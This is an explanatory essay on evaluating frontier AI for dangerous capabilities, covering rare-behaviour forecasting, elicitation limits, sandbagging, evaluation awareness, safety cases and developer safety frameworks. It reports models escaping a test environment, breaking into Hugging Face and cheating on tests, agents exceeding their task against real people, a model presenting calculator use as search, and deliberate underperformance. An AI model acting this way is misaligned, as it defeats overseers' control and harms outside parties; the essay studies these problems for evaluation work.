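A null result doesn't show how close a test came to finding danger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict how a language model will behave after release. A model's answers are partly random, so a question it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer on any one try the question's "elicitation probability", and they can measure it even if no harmful answer appears in the test.

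The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each question in a small test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 50 for the most dangerous question in 100,000. Even if none of the first 1,000 questions produced a harmful answer, the trend shows that harmful answers are likely at a larger scale.

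Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They tested it on sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample, and assumed that questions asked after release would come from the same source as the test questions.

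Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how much depends on that sample being representative. Using real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. If one rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest and is missing from the sample, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and studying those more closely won't correct the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The approach is promising for failures that a developer can already measure, but of little use for failures that nobody has thought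 of.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each 10,000 times. To avoid sampling so many answers, they made an unsafe version of each model, sampled its answers, and gave each answer less weight if the original model was less likely to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one question may be a poor guide to another.

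In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in a language model from its answers alone. They break a rare event into more likely steps and multiply the probabilities, just as four successive one-in-ten chances make a chance of one in 10,000. They estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 queries. These probabilities apply to prompts that the method generates, so they are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often users will see the behaviour.

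OpenAI has tried to make its test questions more representative by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and letting a new model write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. They also compared it with OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content, such as sexual material, across several GPT-5 models. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests did so in 7. But across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the rates would not change from the previous model. Its worst error was for using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this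 as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulated deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so the company still relies on experts who try to provoke rare failures.

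These methods are better suited to estimating how often a model will do something it can do than to showing that it lacks an ability. A developer can sample thousands of short answers, but a long cyberattack may take days to attempt and fail at any of dozens of steps. The closest thing to an elicitation probability would be a record of how many steps the model completed in each attempt. The developer has much more reason to worry about a model that repeatedly fails at the last step than one that never gets past the first, although both have a success rate of zero.

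## What can tests show about what an AI system cannot do?

An upper bound on a model's success rate applies to the model as its testers used it, and someone else may get better results from the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2, the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows. A later project, Naptime, ran the same model with new scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts.

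A capability test can prove a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model breaks into a practice network without cheating, it can break into that network, and no later failure changes this. If it doesn't get in, the testers know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts they gave it. In their paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper bound on ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out a model's full ability.

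This goes too far if it means that a failure is no evidence, since failing a good test does make the ability less likely. But to judge how good a test is, testers have to rely on assumptions that they can't check by counting failures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set these out in detail, and they come down to four:

- The testers have considered every way the system could cause the harm.
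- A system that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones.
- The testers got as much out of the system as any later user will, or as the system could by acting on its own.
- For models that don't exist yet, warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to respond.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the first three for misuse by people, with a lot of work. They currently see no way to justify them for systems that cause harm on their own.

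### Have the testers thought of every threat?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. By one timeline, models in training had started coordinating exploits through shared infrastructure weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel.

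For years, researchers had discussed the threat of AI systems escaping. But a list of what attackers could do with a released model would not have included it, because the harm happened before release and involved no attacker.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing. The new controls were clearly necessary, but they may make the tests less like a real attack.

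### Do the test tasks stand in for the real ones?

A failed test can rule out a harm only if nobody could cause that harm with a model that fails it. Suppose a company's new model can't break into a practice network by finding flaws in its software. That result isn't very reassuring if an attacker could get into a real network by having the model write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords.

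Other tests set tasks that are much easier than causing the harm itself. CSIS reports a study in which people without expert training wrote plans for recovering a virus. Those who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. But in a trial with 153 people doing laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task.

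Something similar happens with ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

Easy tests are most useful when a model fails them, but in 2026 the strongest models pass. Passing doesn't show that these models could cause the harm, but developers can no longer cite a failure as evidence that the models lack the ability.

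The right test also depends on who would use the model. In August 2026 researchers reported using AI to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. A novice could not have done this, since it took expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. A test that measures only how much a model helps novices would not show what it can do for a well-equipped laboratory.

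### Did the testers get the model's best performance?

To rule out misuse, testers have to get more out of a model than any attacker will, but they don't have to find the limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can start with advantages, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. Testers lose most of these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

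Companies have often got much less out of their models in tests than others could. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives several examples. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to give the model several attempts.

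More careful elicitation takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that usually takes at least one or two weeks. Testers first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the scaffolding that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and check for cheating. Even this process can't include techniques that haven't been invented yet, so developers need to leave a margin for later improvements.

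#### Models that recognise tests

Elicitation can also fail because a model performs differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three major companies did better than its predecessors.

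This shows what models can recognise when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or what they do as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers adjusted models' awareness of being tested, and the effects on safety-related behaviour differed in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But the same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show.

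A model recognising that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it would choose to do than for tests of what it can do. Recognising a capability test doesn't make the score misleading unless the model also tries less hard or cheats.

#### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) checked whether testers could detect it. One team trained five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model.

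Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training the sandbagging models on one correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked less well as a detector. *When can we trust model evaluations?* explains that training helps because a model that fails on purpose gives wrong answers, and training on correct answers changes whatever produces the wrong ones. A failure after such training is therefore much better evidence of inability than a failure without it.

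Taylor and colleagues warn against relying too much on their result. They had built the underperformance into the models, and it may be harder to remove from a model that underperforms for its own reasons. The method also needs someone who can supply a correct answer. Barnett and Thiergart objected in 2024 that no one could do this for abilities beyond those of human experts, such as finding kinds of security flaws that people haven't discovered. That objection matters more now that models find previously unknown flaws by themselves.

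### Do the warning signs come early enough?

Developers also use tests of today's models to judge whether the next one will be safe to train. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently show either. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code, but for most pairs of abilities the order is a guess, and both could appear at once.

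The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then calculates the task length at which a model's predicted chance of success falls to 50%. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it used the trend in time horizons to estimate an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months.

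By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the strongest models. In January METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The next month it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. As the newsletter Understanding AI explained, METR needs tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit on the estimate, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

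METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours. It could still have recognised a much more capable model, but could no longer measure how much more capable one model was than another.

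Forecasts have not made up for this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that she predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Another group measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the time horizon for such problems would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and that set of tasks is also nearly saturated.

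In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the length more than triples in six months, so a six-month safety margin has to allow for tasks of over three working weeks.

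METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence of a weakness, though the models failed under particular conditions.

Tests just before release may also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge while developers are still building the system, as happened at OpenAI in July.

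### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even without any safeguards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give its standard structure:

1. A team of experts identifies ways that users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
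2. The team designs test tasks that the system would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of these plans.
3. The system fails the tasks even after training on them.
4. That kind of training reliably brings out the ability in systems that have it.
5. The system will stay incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The experts are about as good at finding harmful plans as the people and systems they are worried about.

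Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue first that their systems are unable to do harm and then, as systems improve, to rely on three other arguments. A control argument is that safeguards would stop a capable system from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system wouldn't do harm even if it could. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have reason to trust.

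*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The threat is that the model helps someone without security training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To support the claim, it tests the model on security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text, and compares the results with those of people at each skill level. It must also show that its testers elicited the model's abilities properly and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

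The template includes "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly on, or a government might have private data that brings out more of the model's ability. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline. The developer can't take an open-weight model offline, because anyone can download its weights and keep a copy.

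Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. As with the collider arguments, this could show that an argument is doubtful overall even if each of its claims is very likely.

By late 2026, developers of the strongest models could no longer make this argument about cyberattacks in general. According to The Decoder, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out an entire attack on a network, though AISI assumed that only weakly defended networks would be affected at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, reportedly did slightly better in similar simulations. AISI also found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier.

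The table gives a rough judgement of where the argument still works.

| System and harm | Can the developer still argue inability? |
|---|---|
| A model well behind the strongest ones, for most catastrophic harms | Usually, if it fails easy tests even after training on them |
| The strongest models, attacks on weakly defended networks | No |
| The strongest models, attacks on well-defended infrastructure | Only with difficulty, because failures in a simulation may reflect weak elicitation |
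| The strongest models, helping novices make a biological weapon | Not from written tests, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 |
| The strongest models, letting an ordinary person build a nuclear weapon | Yes, because a model can't supply enriched uranium or the facilities |

The nuclear argument is the most secure because it depends on a physical obstacle rather than on a test the model failed. It is weaker for a state that already has the materials and needs expertise.

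### What safety engineers object to

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from industries such as nuclear power and aviation without adopting the most important practices. Engineers in those industries begin a safety case when they begin the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases are mostly about whether to release a finished model, and the argument for safety is that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they consider a plane safe mainly because of the design decisions they made to prevent accidents.

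For an AI model, such a record might begin with what the developer did about information on weapons in the training data. It would then explain what danger remained, which safeguards the developer added in response, and who accepted the risk that was left. Without this work, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision. They also criticise the cyber template because it gives evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the two.

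A case limited to release is too narrow, and would not have covered OpenAI's July incident. Evidence from development would also make the argument depend less on the model failing tests. If a developer has removed most of the information about a weapon from the training data, it has a reason to expect that the model lacks the relevant abilities, and that reason doesn't depend on how well its testers wrote their instructions. But AI developers often have to train a model to find out what a design change will do, whereas aircraft engineers can usually calculate it. Better records would therefore supplement capability tests without replacing them.

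### Who should have to prove what?

Under one common approach to AI testing, a model counts as safe enough to release unless testers find evidence of danger. Some people in AI safety argue that developers should instead have to show that their models are safe. Their main reasons are that releasing a dangerous system could do far more harm than delaying a safe one, that testers may be unable to detect some dangers, and that developers have more money, expertise and access than outside testers. They usually compare this to the rule for medicines, which companies in the United States can't sell until a regulator has reviewed their evidence.

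Critics answer that drug regulators have sometimes held back safe and effective medicines, and that nobody knows what proof of safety would look like for a general AI system. The requirement would ban AI development if regulators took it literally, and otherwise might only make developers produce thousands of pages of paperwork that had little to do with safety.

Barnett and Thiergart accept something close to the first outcome. They want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts to review them. They think development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. Since they think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, their rule would probably stop such development now.

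Stein-Perlman found in 2025 that the test results in AI companies' safety reports mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI's model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not explain how the scores supported that judgement. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. None of this shows that the models were dangerous, but readers couldn't tell what results would have changed either company's conclusion. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports also leave out the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

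Another objection to shifting the burden of proof is that companies won't produce strong safety cases for the most dangerous systems, whoever ought to bear the burden. Suppose a company had to show that the chance of it ever causing an existential catastrophe was below 0.25%. It would need security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing its models. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. Even if very favourable evidence reduced the chance of scheming to 3%, the company would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of twelve. This could take many years, and a company that paused for that long would fall behind less careful rivals. On this view, researchers should concentrate on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, since a company is unlikely to stop just because it can't prove safety.

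This is a plausible forecast of how companies will behave when they compete without regulation. It is weaker if a law binds all the competitors, and it doesn't justify trusting a failed test more than the evidence supports. Companies could also do much more without proving safety to such a high standard. Stein-Perlman asks them to publish their results, how they interpret those results and what would change their minds, which he thinks should be easy.

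Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator also hear a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. The proposal still seems useful for AI, because the developer writes the safety case and may have little reason to look for flaws in it.

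Deciding who bears the burden of proof does not settle how much evidence they need. Suppose one rule requires testers to show that a system is dangerous but accepts evidence of a closely related ability as enough, while another requires developers to show that it is safe but accepts any report with low test scores. The first rule could easily stop more dangerous releases than the second.

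## How do AI developers' safety frameworks turn "might" into a trigger?

AI developers set two evidential thresholds in their safety frameworks. The first determines which hazards the company will track. The second determines when a model counts as having reached a capability threshold for one of those hazards, which obliges the company to add protections. A company that tests carefully for help with biological weapons but doesn't track cyberattacks could follow all its own rules and still release a model able to shut down a power grid.

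METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Much of this design goes back to 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on what they called responsible scaling policies. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he calls the "if" part of an if-then commitment a tripwire, meaning a capability that calls for strong and possibly expensive protections. His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

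Companies published their first tripwires with little explanation of how they had chosen them, according to Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He proposes that a tripwire should meet five conditions:

- there is a plausible account of how a widely released model with this capability would add to the risks society already faces;
- reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult protections;
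- without them, there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion;
- the description is precise enough to guide the design of a test;
- the capability might emerge fairly soon.

Karnofsky asks for difficult protections because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible. This agrees with the earlier cost calculation, in which a cheap precaution needs very little evidence. His damage condition also takes countermeasures into account. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their fraud detection after the first incidents, before the losses became enormous.

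He pairs each tripwire with a "limit evaluation", which is the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run and that any model capable of passing the limit evaluation would also pass. To find out which steps are hardest, they could have a human expert play a future model and advise amateurs over a messaging app.

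A model that passes a limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But no harder test would be available, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the capability is there and act. This rule is useful because it stops a developer from answering every bad result by asking for another test. Its main weakness is that a laboratory trial with amateurs can take months, and by then the developer may have a much more capable model.

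### Which hazards get onto the list

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 and the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 had very similar entry criteria.

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Someone can identify a path to the catastrophe and at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate | Someone can identify a path to the harm |
| Severity | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
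| Novelty | Nobody could do this at the same scale or cost without advanced AI | The same |
| Speed | The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | The same |
| Testing | Covered by the need for a scenario that testers can simulate | Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the harm |
| Hazards on the list | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |

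Both companies called the first criterion "plausible". Describing a causal path to the harm was enough to meet it, without showing that the harm was likely or that any existing model could cause it. This excludes harms with no described mechanism, but little else. The novelty criterion works much like Hansson's test of alternative causes, since it excludes harms that people could already cause without the technology.

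The requirement for a test is harder to justify, because a hazard is no less dangerous if nobody knows how to measure it. Requiring a test makes sense for a numerical trigger, but requiring one before tracking a hazard can reward developers for not studying it, just as a chemical company can protect its product by never studying its effects. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 left out highly persuasive AI. The company said it did not yet understand the capability well enough. OpenAI had a second list, called research categories, for hazards that did not meet its criteria, including models that undermine safeguards or copy themselves without permission. It promised to study these hazards but set no capability thresholds for them.

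The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, resembled those research categories more than the outside attacks the main list was designed for. OpenAI later reported that the safeguards it already used for customers would probably have prevented the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It was not applying them in its own tests. A deadline would help. If a company has no test for a plausible hazard after, say, a year, it could be required to explain what general protections it is relying on instead.

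The lists also depend on how severe a harm must be to qualify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they led to OpenAI's most important decision of the year. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses other harms elsewhere.

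### Four rules for deciding that a model has reached a threshold

Once a hazard is on the list, the developer needs a rule for when to respond. Developers have used four rules, sometimes more than one for the same model.

| Act when | Example | How it produces misses | How it produces false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has shown the capability | OpenAI's finding in September 2026 that its model Astra met its highest cyber threshold | Proof comes late, or nobody can safely run the test that would supply it | The model cheated or had memorised the answers |
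| Nobody can rule the capability out | Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | The company wrongly thinks that weak tests have ruled it out | Evidence of safety is hard to get, even for a safe model |
| The model passes an easier warning test | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | The dangerous capability doesn't depend on what the test measures | The gap between the test and the real task is large |
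| The company expects the capability soon | OpenAI's planning for cyberattacks in December 2025 | Progress is faster than the forecast | Progress stalls |

Waiting for a demonstration is the least burdensome rule while models are harmless, but it is poorly suited to catastrophic hazards because the most convincing demonstration would be the catastrophe itself. Even a safe demonstration may come months after the model gained the capability.

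If developers must add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a dangerous capability, a company with poor tests will have to add them, which gives it a reason to improve the tests. But Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a company that took the rule literally would have to protect every model. The rule works only if the company specifies what counts as ruling out a capability, such as a negative result on a test with a known detection rate. Otherwise, two companies could look at the same results and both follow the rule, even though only one of them added safeguards.

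Outsiders can check warning tests more easily, because the developer can set the passing score in advance. These tests overlap with the rule about ruling out a capability. Suppose the only reason for thinking that a model can't help make a weapon is that it fails biology questions. When a later model answers them correctly, the developer can no longer rule the capability out. A developer that treats this result as a warning may only run more tests, while one that has promised to act on unresolved doubt has to add safeguards.

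Acting on a forecast is mainly useful for protections that take a long time to build, such as security strong enough to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing a model's weights. A developer that waited for any kind of test result might not have time to build these protections.

### How wide should the safety margin be?

A warning has to come early enough for the company to notice it and respond. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. The company tests every two months and needs six months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level on one test, so the company notices two months later and has safeguards in place six months after that. Eight months is enough for two doublings, so the warning level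 should be 40 / 2<sup>2</sup> = 10 hours.

If the length doubled every two months instead, there would be four doublings and the warning level would fall to 2.5 hours. So a margin that was wide enough last year can be too narrow now, even if the company tests just as often. Another reason for a wider margin is that estimates of these task lengths can be several times too high or too low.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests that left a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and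 rough predictions instead.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement that its staff make a case that each model was far enough from the threshold. This is more honest than using a number that nobody could support. But outsiders can check a sixfold margin more easily than a judgment of "far enough", which is largely a matter of opinion.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required the company to treat a model as over a threshold if staff couldn't show that it was far enough below. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored about 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63%. Anthropic said it could no longer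 rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had done so. It added filters to block help with biological weapons and tightened security around the model's weights. It did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day.

A written plan is far from a working weapon, so this evidence would not have met a rule that required a demonstration. But it was a good reason to stop relying on the model's inability, because the improvement was large and the tests had been Anthropic's main source of reassurance.

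In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests. The following month it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold, but it treated the system as High anyway and activated the corresponding safeguards, having had a few weeks to prepare since the June forecast.

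In 2025, Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in the company's warning tests for cyberattacks, though the company judged that it had not reached the dangerous capability itself. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections. In August it reported that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released that model with additional protections while it continued testing. The different responses suggest that the alert alone did not determine what the company did.

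According to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025), OpenAI was planning by December 2025 as though new models could pose a High risk. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work.

None of these decisions has clearly been a false alarm or a success. Nobody used Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent to cause a biological catastrophe, but we would expect that whether the safeguards worked or the models were never capable enough.

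### OpenAI and Astra, August to October 2026

OpenAI's framework has a level called Critical, above High. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. All of OpenAI's earlier models had been at High or below.

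The company isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to tools and networks, and began monitoring every run in which the model acted as an agent. It also halted any work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence about Astra preliminary, and cited it, together with the Hugging Face incident, as the reason for further safeguards.

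Two weeks later, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

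This case is unusually good evidence about how a trigger performs, because the doubt was resolved within a month and the suspicion was correct. If OpenAI had waited for its final assessment, it would have started the extra precautions 25 days later. During those days its staff were running a model that could break into well-protected systems, so the testing was dangerous. One correct alarm doesn't show how often the same rule would be wrong, but it does show that a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a hazard can reflect a real danger and not only a wish for publicity.

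The trigger was still late in one respect, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped their test environments at least three times in the weeks before the announcement. Those escapes happened with safeguards deliberately lowered, and the new controls on test environments were partly a response to them.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls that followed.

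### The rules in December 2026

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

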